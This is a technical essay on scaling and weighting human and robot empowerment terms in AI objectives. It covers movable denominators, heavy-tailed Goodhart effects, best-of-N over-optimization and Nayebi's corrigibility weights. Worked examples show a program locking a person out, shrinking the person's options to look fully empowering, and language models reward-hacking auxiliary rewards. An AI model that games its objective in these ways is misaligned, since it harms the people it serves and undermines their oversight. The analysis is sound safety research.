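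The standard deviation has the same faults, and it also depends on how many times each plan appears in the list. If the program lists Stay twice, perhaps because two versions differ in some trivial detail, the exchange rate rises from about 2,170 to about 2,450. That is above the threshold of 2,380, so the program stays instead of expanding. The standard deviation is also a poor guide to the extremes of a heavy-tailed term, one that is occasionally enormous.

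Scaling by the starting value avoids this dependence on the list, but it sets no limit on how much a term can grow. The human's term can fall by at most 0.9 from its starting value, while the program's rises by 0.1 for every 170 bits it gains. In the example, Lock out scores the same as Stay, because a tenfold increase for the program cancels the person's total loss. If Lock out allowed 163 tokens instead of 100, it would outscore both Stay and Expand. The danger is greater when the program starts small. With a starting limit of one token, the exchange rate is 25.5 and the program locks the person out immediately.

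This method has some merit for people who have little. A person who starts with 1 bit gets a rate of 1,530, six times that of the person with 6 bits. But the rate grows without limit as the starting value approaches zero, and it is undefined at zero.

### Denominators that the robot can move

So far the denominators have been the same for every plan. If the program instead scores each plan by the denominators that would apply after it is carried out, it can improve its score by changing the scale.

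Suppose the person's ceiling is recomputed from the actions currently available. The person has 6 of 6.97 possible bits, which contributes 0.775 to the sum. The program then disables two of the person's five buttons and makes the other three work perfectly. The person now has 27 outcomes instead of 64, or 4.75 bits, but the ceiling has also fallen to 3 log₂ 3 = 4.75 bits, so the person's term rises to its maximum of 0.9.

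The program can take this much further. If it leaves the person a single working yes/no button, the person has 1 bit out of a possible 1 and counts as fully empowered. Combined with all 100 tokens for the program, this plan scores a perfect 1.0, compared with 0.79 for Expand. (The same trick on the program's side is harmless. A program that permanently limited itself to 10 tokens would count as fully empowered too.)

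Recomputed ranges have a similar weakness. A program would widen the human's range by building the means to lock the person out, even if it never used them. Every later human loss would then count for less in the weighted sum.

Freezing the denominators at deployment removes these incentives, provided the program can't edit the stored numbers. But frozen numbers go out of date. If the program's denominator stays at 1,700 while its real limit grows, its term can exceed 1, and at 900 tokens it could outweigh the human's maximum. The designer can prevent this by clipping the term, which means replacing E_R/1,700 with the smaller of that number and 1, so the program's contribution can never exceed 0.1.

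Clipping the human's term in the same way would be a mistake. If new tools gave the person 20 bits and the term stopped counting at 6.97, the program could take away the other 13 without lowering the weighted sum, leaving the person about one option in 8,400. It is probably safer to freeze the denominator for both terms and clip only the robot's. Each human bit then adds the same 0.129 to the sum, however many the person has, but the program again has an incentive to inflate the human's term with useless switches.

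Bounded terms already appear in some safety proposals. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) assumes a known bound on the ordinary task utility and notes that a designer could clip or scale it into another range, such as −1 to 1. Nayebi's penalty for side effects averages changes in quantities that all lie between 0 and 1, so it always stays in that range and needs no denominator that varies with the situation. Nayebi uses these bounds mainly to guarantee that some terms take priority over others.

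### The scaling term in attainable utility preservation

An older proposal did use a varying denominator. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, wanted an agent to carry out its task without causing side effects that nobody had thought to forbid. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes it for changing its ability to achieve them. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could get for that goal if it took action a in state s and pursued the goal from then on. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the reward is

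R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Turner and colleagues added the scale because the size of the Q values is arbitrary. Multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change which behaviour it favours, so it shouldn't make the penalty ten times as large. In the terms used above, they divide the penalty by the starting value, which they recompute in every state.

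The scale makes values of λ comparable across environments. In most of the small grid worlds, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the level. It can't pursue any auxiliary goal afterwards, so the penalty equals the scale and the total is 1 − λ. An agent with λ above 1 therefore never finishes the level, regardless of which random auxiliary goals it has. With the default λ of 0.67 and 30 random auxiliary goals, the version that plans several steps ahead avoided the side effect in all five test worlds.

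The conversion is still incomplete because it depends on where the zero of the auxiliary rewards is set. Adding 1 to every auxiliary reward doesn't change the agent's preferences among courses of action that don't end the level, but with the discount factor of 0.996 it adds 250 to each Q value. The auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no Q value exceeded 250 before. The scale therefore at least doubles, and the penalty for any action that doesn't end the level falls by at least half. Turner and colleagues prove that such shifts don't affect the penalty if the designer scales by the penalty of some mild action instead. Empowerment doesn't have this problem because its zero isn't arbitrary.

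It does share the problem of a denominator that grows with the agent's abilities. Suppose the agent's total ability to achieve auxiliary goals is 100. Doubling it in one action incurs a penalty of λ. If the agent instead doubles it through many small increases, the denominator rises with each one, and the penalties add up to only λ ln 2, or about 0.69λ. After the doubling, a change of any given size incurs half the penalty it would have before.

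The follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, dropped the scale and averaged the raw penalties. It raised λ gradually during training, from 0.001 to 0.1. The paper tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life in which careless movement can destroy living patterns. On the task with randomly spawning cells, the penalized agent earned 111 percent of the reward of an agent with no penalty and caused 39 percent as many side effects.

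So careful tuning can replace normalization, at least in a game. But the value of λ is then meaningful only in the environment in which the designers tuned it. In a separate test on an easier task, a final λ of 0.1 gave a reward of 30.9, while 0.5 gave 12.1 and 5 gave zero because the agent stopped moving.

### Normalizing rewards for language models separately

Developers who train language models on several rewards have recently run into the same conflict of scales. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to each question. It scores each answer, then subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's "advantage". The model learns to produce more answers like those with high advantages. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up first and then normalize the total.

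*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. (In the decision between Stay, Expand and Lock out, the program's weighted term varies 27 times as much as the person's.) MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards together, which makes both correlations 0.71.

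Ichihara and colleagues saw this effect when they trained small models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by not writing in Japanese. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69 and accuracy was 0.66. A separate language model judged the translations against those of the untrained model. It preferred the GRPO translations in 35.6 percent of cases and the MO-GRPO translations in 68.8 percent.

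When the same model translated into Chinese, 68.7 percent of its outputs under GRPO weren't in Chinese. Normalizing the rewards with MO-GRPO reduced this to 5.6 percent, while keeping GRPO and adding a large penalty for such outputs to the readability reward reduced it to 1.2 percent. Correcting what a term measures can matter more than rescaling it, as the board of switches also shows.

Ichihara and colleagues also compared a recomputed denominator with a frozen one. For the frozen version, they measured each reward's mean and variance once, on translation data from 2021, and used those numbers throughout training. The model didn't exploit the readability score with either version, and the recomputed one did slightly better. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for every group. But they found that the statistics differ between kinds of text, which can make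 training with frozen numbers unstable. A language model in training isn't choosing plans that shrink its denominator, so this comparison provides little evidence about manipulation.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, also normalizes each reward separately. It then rescales the combined advantages across the whole batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The method was motivated by a different fault in GRPO. Suppose the model writes two answers and each can earn two rewards of 1. If the first answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. With separate normalization, the advantages are twice as large when the second answer earns both rewards as when it earns one.

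However, the size of a difference within a single reward is still lost. In a group of two, any difference becomes −0.71 and 0.71, so a loss of 6 human bits and a loss of 0.001 human bits would count equally. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn musical scores into programs, uses GDPO with a small constant added to each standard deviation. Engineers usually add such a constant to avoid dividing by zero, but a larger one would also reduce the influence of very small differences. With a constant of 0.1 bits, a human term whose standard deviation is 0.001 bits would have about a hundredth of its normal influence. The designer would then have to decide how small a human loss must be to be negligible, which is another value judgement.

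In Liu and colleagues' tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.4 percent on problems from the AIME mathematics competition after training with GDPO, and 23.1 percent after training with GRPO. GDPO's gains over GRPO on other benchmarks were mostly smaller, and GRPO scored slightly higher on a few.

The experiments with weights are more relevant here. In these, a larger model received rewards for correct answers and for short ones. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5 was meant to make correctness the priority, but with GDPO it changed the share of over-long answers on AIME by only 1.3 and 0.6 percentage points. The model still kept its answers short because that was much easier than getting them right, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Robot bits are probably also the easier objective, since a program can get them from a log file.

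Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. Accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, and the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. The equivalent for empowerment would be to count the robot's term only while the human has some minimum number of bits. With a minimum of 6, the program in the constructed example would stay. A gain in the robot's term could still outweigh a loss of human bits above the minimum.

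Ichihara and colleagues warn that their equal weights suit objectives of equal importance, and may be a poor choice when one is safety and the other is style. In their last experiment, they trained models on two conflicting rewards, one that tends to favour long answers and another for matching a reference length. With equal weights, MO-GRPO left both scores close to those of the untrained model, which they regard as the right outcome.

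### How many bits a language-model agent has

These systems normalize rewards for things like accuracy or length, or an agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, but none normalizes empowerment. To normalize the empowerment of a real AI system, a designer would first have to measure it, and the 1,700 bits in the example are only an upper bound.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) provides a way to do that from records of what an agent saw and did. Its method, EELMA, estimates effective empowerment, which measures how much an observer can learn from an agent's current action about a state a random number of steps later. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* favours this measure partly because it requires only samples of actual behaviour.

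EELMA converts each text into a list of numbers and trains neural networks to score how well a later observation fits an earlier one. One score uses the earlier observation alone, and the other also uses the action the agent took. If knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to recognize, the action had a lot of influence. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

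The networks learn by picking the true later observation out of a batch of K candidates, a technique known as contrastive learning. If f_j is the score of candidate j, the training objective for one example is

log₂ [ e^(f_true) / ((1/K) Σ e^(f_j)) ]

The true candidate is part of the sum, so the fraction can't exceed K and the objective can't exceed log₂ K. Song and colleagues use batches of 256, which gives a ceiling of 8 bits.

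The batch size sets this ceiling on the training objectives, but not on the estimate that Song and colleagues report, because they subtract the raw scores and leave out the sum. Large values would probably still be unreliable, because the scores hardly change once the networks pick the right candidate almost every time. Song and colleagues warn that finite batches can bias the estimate, and some of their values are negative, which true empowerment can't be.

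A designer who used the training objective as the robot's term would unintentionally normalize it. A program with 1,700 bits of influence would register at most 8. At the raw weights of 0.9 and 0.1, its full gain would offset 0.89 human bits instead of 189. Any protection this gives depends on the batch size, which engineers choose for other reasons, such as memory. With a batch of 65,536, the ceiling would be 16 bits and the program could offset twice as many human bits. If the designer also divided by 1,700, the robot's term would be scaled down twice and almost vanish.

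Song and colleagues measured values far below 8 bits. In their tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, on a set of simulated websites called WebArena, averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.71 bits per action. In small puzzles where they could calculate the true value, their estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. When they added boxes or disks to these puzzles, the agents' effective empowerment fell relative to the maximum possible, so a ceiling is a worse guide to an agent's actual influence in harder environments.

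The estimates do respond to something like power. In one test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel. Typing a valid password scored 0.15 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.11 bits.

But they also respond to useless influence. On the simulated copy of Reddit, the open model Qwen2.5-32B left the test site in 41 percent of its runs, mostly for the real Reddit. This raised its estimated empowerment even though it failed the tasks. In a customer-service test where all the models did badly, the smaller ones had higher estimated empowerment than the larger ones because they invented many different invalid commands and received many different error messages. Dividing by a ceiling wouldn't correct this, since the error messages raise the measured bits but not the ceiling.

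## Choosing the best of very many plans

Two terms that have been normalized to similar typical values can still have very different extremes, and the extremes decide which plan scores highest.

In an invented example, a robot scores each plan by H + 0.01 R, where H and R are the rescaled terms for the human and the robot. The two terms are independent across plans. H follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. R has a Pareto tail with exponent 2, so the share of plans with R above r is 1/r² for any r above 1. Half of the plans have an R below 1.42, but one in 10,000 has an R above 100.

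The largest R among N plans is typically about √N, while the largest H grows much more slowly, roughly as √(2 ln N).

| Plans compared | Best human value | Typical best robot value, weighted | Average human value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 0.3 |
| 100,000,000 | 5.7 | 100 | 0.03 |

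Searching more plans helps the human up to about 10,000 plans. The best weighted robot value overtakes the best human value at about 200,000. With a million plans, one would leave the human almost five standard deviations above average, but the robot nearly always chooses another that is about average for the human and enormously valuable to itself.

Dividing R by its standard deviation doesn't help much. The standard deviation of this R is infinite in theory, but a little over 3 in a sample of a million plans. Dividing by that would only move the crossover to between two and three million plans.

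### The theorem on heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens for a whole class of distributions. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They study a score X + V, where V is what people want and X is the error in measuring it. In one of their models of optimization, the agent takes any plan that scores at least t, and t then rises without limit. They assume that

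- X and V are independent;
- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which means that when two independent draws of X have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it;
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail, so that t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1.

Under these assumptions, the average of V among the plans that score at least t returns to its average among all plans:

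E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

X can be the weighted robot term and V the weighted human term, because the proof doesn't require X to be an error. Kwa and colleagues don't discuss empowerment, but the constructed example meets all four conditions.

The human's term falls back because, when the threshold is high, being better for the human hardly improves a plan's chance of qualifying. Suppose a plan needs a score of 100. A plan with H = 0 needs a weighted robot value of 100, and a plan with H = 1 needs 99. Values above 99 are only (100/99)² = 1.02 times as common as values above 100, so the second plan is only 1.02 times as likely to qualify. At a threshold of 10, it would be 1.23 times as likely. As the threshold rises, this ratio approaches 1, and the qualifying plans end up with almost the same mix of human values as all the plans. To reach 100 through the human's term alone, a plan would need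 a human value 100 standard deviations above average, which practically never occurs.

A smaller weight on the robot only raises the number of plans this takes. The crossover comes at about 30 million plans with a weight of 0.001, and at about 60 trillion with a weight of one in a million. Both numbers are small compared with the number of texts a program can write. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, there are over two quadrillion different texts of just three tokens. Those texts wouldn't behave like independent draws, but a program wouldn't need to list them all, because a good search method finds extreme plans without checking every ordinary one.

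Testing may not reveal the problem either. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study best-of-N selection in *Whether or Where?*. In this method, a language model writes N answers and a scoring model picks one. They prove that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of candidates has little effect until N is around 1/δ. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, the true quality of the chosen answer rose and then fell as N grew when the errors had the heaviest tail. With a milder heavy tail, it did not fall within 512 candidates, though their theory implies that it eventually must. A designer who tested the weight of 0.01 on 10,000 plans would likewise see the human's outcome improve almost throughout the test.

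### When the terms are not independent

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical companion to an early version of the theorem, includes a short proof that if the terms are independent, selecting a plan does no worse on average than choosing one at random. Readers of the original post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, objected that an outcome no worse than average is hardly "catastrophic". The reply was that a random plan from a very capable system might put the world in a random state, which would be bad enough to count as catastrophic.

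Human and robot empowerment are unlikely to be independent, because humans and robots often compete for the same resources. Suppose that in the constructed example each doubling of R from its lowest value lowers H by half a standard deviation. With 100 million plans, the best R is about 10,000, or 13 doublings, and the chosen plan leaves H about 6 standard deviations below average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure harms the goal, and it calls the return to the average the weak form. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case where large errors tend to occur when the goal is small, so maximizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum. Dependence can also help people. If the plans that gave the robot the most influence were those in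 which it served people best, selecting for R would raise H too.

Light tails aren't enough to protect the human if the terms are dependent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal, and X is also normal when V is within one standard deviation of its average but zero otherwise. Almost all of the highest scores then come from large values of X, which occur only when V is near its average, so selection keeps V there. If X had the same normal distribution whatever the value of V, selection would raise V without limit. Setting X to zero for the plans with the highest and lowest V therefore makes the outcome worse.

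Something similar can happen when plans come in two kinds. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider correct answers that score higher on average and wrong answers whose scores vary more. With normal distributions, the best wrong answer catches up at roughly

n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

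Suppose that plans that serve the human score 1 higher on average than plans that expand the robot, but have a standard deviation of 1 instead of 1.25. The formula gives a threshold of e⁸, or about 3,000 plans. Above that number, the robot increasingly chooses plans that expand it, even though neither kind of plan has a heavy-tailed distribution of scores.

### The borderline case

With independent terms, whether the weight keeps its effect depends on how fast the robot's tail falls. If both terms are normal, the chosen plan keeps a fixed share of the best human gain on offer, however many plans the robot compares:

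w_H σ_H / √(w_H² σ_H² + w_R² σ_R²)

Here σ_H and σ_R are the standard deviations. If normalization makes them equal, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 preserve 99 percent of that gain.

The exponential tail lies between the normal and the Pareto. The share of plans with R above r is now e^(−r/b), where b is the average of R. A plan with human value h reaches the score t if R is at least (t − w_H h)/w_R, and the chance of that is

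e^(−(t − w_H h)/(w_R b)) = e^(−t/(w_R b)) × e^(λh), where λ = w_H/(w_R b)

The first factor is the same for every h. Raising the threshold makes qualifying plans rarer but doesn't change their mix, as long as it is high enough that the required R is positive for all the human values that matter. The second factor favours plans that are better for the human, by the same ratio at every threshold. If h is normal with standard deviation σ, multiplying its distribution by e^(λh) moves the mean up by λσ², so the chosen plan keeps a human gain of

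(w_H / w_R) × σ² / b

With an exchange rate of 100, a σ of 1 bit and a b of 50 bits, the human gains 2 bits whether the robot compares ten thousand plans or ten billion. Doubling the exchange rate doubles the gain to 4 bits, but the robot has to compare more plans to reach it.

Gui and colleagues prove a matching result for selection with errors. If the true reward has an upper limit, the chosen candidate's true reward approaches that limit when errors are normal, plateaus when they are exponential, and returns to the average when their tails are heavier. For tails that fall like e^(−x^c), *When is Goodhart catastrophic* places the switch between the two extremes at c = 1.

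### The tail of a logarithm

Empowerment is the logarithm of a number of options, so its tail is lighter than that of the number itself. Suppose the number of options open to the robot has a Pareto tail with exponent a, so that the share of plans with more than m options is m^(−a). The share with more than e bits of empowerment is then 2^(−ae), which is the borderline case with b = 1/(a ln 2). Even when a is 1, which makes the tail so heavy that the average number of options is infinite, b is only 1.44 bits. At an exchange rate of 100, the plateau would then be about 69 standard deviations above average, far beyond what any search would find, so in practice the human's term would determine the choice.

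Copying channels side by side removes this protection, because the bits of independent copies add up. If the number of copies that a plan pays for has a Pareto tail, so does the number of bits. If the number of copies is instead the product of many independent factors, such as money raised, chips per dollar and programs per chip, it tends towards a log-normal distribution, which is also subexponential. Kwa and colleagues mention financial returns as a familiar heavy-tailed quantity, and if a robot spent trading profits on copies of itself, its empowerment would be heavy-tailed too.

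People can't copy themselves, so the human term will probably keep a light tail while the robot's becomes heavy, which is the combination the theorem requires.

Finite hardware rules out an infinite tail, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge the same for language models, whose inputs are finite. They still treat a distribution as heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the values it can take and those values get large enough. In the example with a million plans, a physical limit would protect the human only if it kept R below about 500. Clipping the robot's term would impose such a limit.

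### Larger ranges and estimation errors

So far, strong optimization has meant comparing more plans from the same distribution, but it can also mean that more becomes achievable. If new hardware makes the robot's typical gains a thousand times larger, the human can lose most of the available gain even when neither term has a heavy tail. Suppose both terms are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, and the human's term has weight 1 and the robot's 0.01. The human then keeps practically all of the available gain. After the robot's standard deviation rises a thousandfold, the human keeps 10 percent, whether the robot compares a hundred plans or a billion. Updating the robot's denominator would fix this, but it barely slows the crossover in the Pareto example.

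Estimation errors cause a separate problem, because the robot chooses by estimated empowerment. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the winning candidate tends to have the largest error, and the overestimate grows with the number of candidates. Suppose the human's true empowerment under each plan and the error in estimating it are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of a million plans then appears to be 6.9 above average but is only 3.4 above, so the plan is still good, but half the apparent gain is error.

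No exchange rate can correct errors in the human's term, because they would remain even if the robot's term had a weight of zero. But an imperfect estimate needn't cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount, which still ranks everything correctly. The damage depends on whether the errors are concentrated in the plans that optimization favours. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as optimization gets stronger: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or an immediate decline.

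### Over-optimized scores in language models

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed that accuracy under best-of-N selection can rise and then fall as the number of answers grows. A small Llama model generated up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model selected the one it scored highest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 answers. On the harder reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. The reward model tended to give higher scores to long answers that looked carefully reasoned, even when they were wrong.

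Yu and colleagues reduced the damage by training a second network on typical answers and using it to lower the scores of atypical ones. When this method chose among 512 answers, accuracy was 81.1 percent on GSM8K but 11.0 percent on BigBench-Hard. Accuracy on BigBench-Hard was 22.1 percent when they ignored the reward model and chose the most typical answer.

Such declines don't always occur. Gui and colleagues examined public data with 32 answers per question and found few failures caused by the top of the score distribution, all of them in code generation. But results with 32 answers are weak evidence about what happens with 512. Errors can also cause declines without being heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models were consistent with light tails, and they suspect that such declines come from dependence between the errors and the true quality.

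An experiment by Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, is closer to the weighted sum of empowerments. They trained language models on a weighted sum of two rewards, a primary one for solving a mathematics problem and an auxiliary one for something easier. In one setting, the auxiliary reward went to any answer below zero, although only about 5 percent of the correct answers were negative. They tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. At every weight, though later at the smaller ones, the model learned to give negative answers almost 100 percent of the time, and its primary reward fell to 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.31 when they trained it on correctness alone.

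With a larger model of 4 billion parameters, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked in that setting. The model solved 61.6 percent of the problems in at least one of four attempts, close to the 63.4 percent it reached when trained on correctness alone. But when the auxiliary reward was for answers shorter than 200 tokens, the model trained with the same weights gave bare guesses averaging 9 tokens and solved only 21.3 percent. Normalizing each reward separately, as Ichihara and colleagues proposed, also led to collapse in both settings.

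Heavy tails can't explain this, because each reward was either 0 or 1. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to how easily the model could earn the auxiliary reward and to how GRPO, the training method, standardizes scores. Suppose that none of eight answers to a hard problem is correct and one is negative. At a weight of 0.1, the negative answer scores 0.1 and the others score 0. Its advantage is 2.65, and would still be 2.65 at a weight of 0.0001, because the standardization cancels the weight when no answer is correct.

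A system that learned to raise human empowerment in this way might face the same difficulty. Whenever it found nothing that helped the human, even a tiny weight on its own empowerment would determine what it learned. Li and colleagues avoided the collapse by giving the auxiliary reward only for correct answers. The larger model then solved 58.1 percent of the problems, and its answers were 44 percent shorter than after training on correctness alone.

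### Making better plans more likely

A robot doesn't have to take the top plan every time. Under soft maximization, it chooses at random but makes better plans more likely. Heitzig and Potham use a rule known as a Boltzmann policy, in which the probability of an action a is proportional to

2^(β Q(a))

where Q(a) is the long-term human power, in bits, that the robot expects after the action. The parameter β sets how strongly it maximizes. At β = 1, one more bit makes an action twice as likely, and at β = 10 it makes it 1,024 times as likely. An infinite β would be ordinary maximization. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite because some actions only seem empowering, either because the robot's model of the world is wrong or because the measure misses some aspect of power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* gives avoiding the risks of over-optimization as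 a reason for the same choice.

The rule limits how far the robot exploits errors. When the human's true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a soft maximizer with β = 1 overestimates the human's gain from its chosen plan by 0.69 on average, compared with 3.4 for a robot that picks the best of a million plans. The true gain also falls to 0.69, so half of the apparent gain is still error. The robot gives up most of the benefit, but it stays among more ordinary plans, where its model is probably more reliable.

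A designer could also apply this rule to a weighted sum that includes a robot term. In the Pareto example, with a million plans and β = 1, the most extreme robot plan typically has a weighted value of 10. The robot is then about a thousand times as likely to choose it as an average plan, but with a million plans available, it does so less than 0.1 percent of the time. With 100 million plans, the value is typically 100, which makes the plan 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as an average one, so the robot almost certainly chooses it. The changeover comes at around 5 million plans instead of 200,000.

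With an exponential tail, soft maximization can work for any number of plans. The factor 2^(β w_R R) grows exponentially with R, while plans with that much R become exponentially rarer. The plans become rarer faster than the factor grows if β × w_R × b × ln 2 is less than 1. For a weight of 0.01 and a b of 50 bits, β has to be below about 2.9.

Developers of language models often soften optimization in another way, by penalizing departures from the model's original behaviour. They usually measure the departure by KL divergence, which can also be expressed in bits. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the score has a heavy tail, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. Suppose a robot originally picks plans at random from the Pareto example, then changes its behaviour so that 1 percent of the time it picks a plan whose weighted robot value is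 above 1,000. This raises its average score by about 20 without any gain for the human, and the divergence is only a quarter of a bit.

Soft maximization also gives each harmful plan some probability, which adds up if there are many of them. Suppose that one plan leaves the human with 10 bits and a thousand others leave the human with none. At β = 1, the good plan is 1,024 times as likely as each of the others, but the robot still picks a bad plan about 49 percent of the time. At β = 2, that falls to 0.1 percent. The designer must therefore set β high enough to avoid the many bad plans and low enough to avoid the few extreme ones. With a heavy tail, the upper limit on β keeps falling as the number of plans grows.

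## Weights set far enough apart to guarantee priority

Soft maximization only makes a harmful trade less likely. A designer could instead set the weights so far apart that the trade never raises the weighted sum, however much the robot gains. Nayebi works this out for an assistant meant to be corrigible, meaning roughly that it accepts shutdown and correction and doesn't manipulate people into or out of either. In an earlier model, the off-switch game, a machine lets people intervene only if it is unsure of its own objective. Nayebi's approach relies on the weights and, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) points out, doesn't need that uncertainty.

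### Five terms and three gaps

In Nayebi's simplest model, the assistant makes one decision. It can act at once, which disables its off-switch, or wait for a person to approve the action or switch it off, or shut itself down. It can also send the person a message. It maximizes α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the weights decrease from α₁ to α₅ and the terms are:

- deference (U₁), which is +1 if the assistant waits and −1 if it acts or shuts itself down;
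- switch access (U₂), which is 0 if the assistant leaves the off-switch as likely to work as before, and falls towards −1 the more it changes that probability;
- truthfulness (U₃), which is +1 if everything in the message is true and −1 otherwise;
- caution (U₄), the penalty for side effects, which runs from 0 down to −1;
- usefulness (U₅), the ordinary task utility, which lies between −B and B.

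Write c for the smallest side-effect penalty other than zero. The weights must satisfy three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c|) α₅

To derive each condition, Nayebi replaces a violation with compliance and assumes that every lower-priority term then gets as bad as possible. An assistant that waits instead of acting gains 2α₁. At worst, its message changes from true to false (a loss of 2α₃), its side effects go from none to the maximum (α₄), and its task utility drops from B to −B (2Bα₅). The gain must exceed the sum of these losses, and halving both sides of that inequality gives the first condition. The weight α₂ doesn't appear because waiting never disables the switch. For the second condition, the assistant replaces a lie with a true statement, which gains 2α₃ and loses at most α₄ + 2Bα₅. For the third, it avoids a side effect, which gains at least |c|α₄ and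 loses at most 2Bα₅.

The argument fails without the bound B, because a large enough task reward would outweigh any finite weights. It also needs the smallest penalty c, because if side effects could be arbitrarily slight, no finite α₄ would rule them all out.

The gaps between weights can be modest when the terms are this tightly bounded. In a constructed example with B = 1 and c = −0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all three conditions.

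### Learned terms and repeated decisions

A real assistant would have to learn these terms from data. Suppose that its estimate of the whole sum is never wrong by more than ε_model, and that its policy falls short of the best possible one by at most ε_ctrl. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure (acting without approval, shutting itself down, lying or causing an avoidable side effect) is at most

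(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

Each margin Δ is the gain from compliance minus the worst-case loss. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, so the second factor is about 11. Keeping failures below 1 percent then requires a combined error below 0.0009 on a sum that can vary by 158. Weights of 200, 150, 110, 100 and 1 would allow an error of 0.07 on a sum that can vary by 872, which is about 14 times as large relative to the sum's range.

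The abstract states that this result holds for terms learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the error in every possible history. The average error can be small even when the error is very large in a few histories, and a strong optimizer is likely to find those histories.

With repeated decisions, a violation now can change what happens in every later round. Nayebi's multi-step theorem discounts later rounds by γ and allows for the worst case, in which each of them goes from the best possible score to the worst. If B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, every margin must exceed

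2B_max × γ/(1 − γ)

At γ = ½ this is 2B_max, which is larger than any possible margin. Nayebi notes that larger weights can't meet the condition once γ reaches ½, and proposes clipping the rewards. But clipping every round in the same way also shrinks the margins, so it doesn't seem to help.

The limit on γ is much lower than ½, because the three margins must fit within the same total. Write k for γ/(1 − γ). Even when |c| is at its maximum of 1, the conditions require α₄, α₃ and α₂ each to exceed 2kB_max, and α₁ to exceed 4kB_max. These lower bounds add up to 10kB_max, which must be less than B_max, so γ must be below 1/11. Nayebi gives 1/3 for this case. Under either limit, the theorem covers only assistants that give the next round very little weight, whereas designers commonly use discount factors like 0.99.

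The bound on failures also gets looser as the number of rounds grows. It contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round, because an error that is tiny when discounted to the first round can correspond to a large mistake in a later one. With γ = 0.05 and ten rounds, the factor is about 540 billion. The theorem's guarantee that people benefit on balance is weaker still, because it requires the expected task utility to be at its maximum in every round and allows no error.

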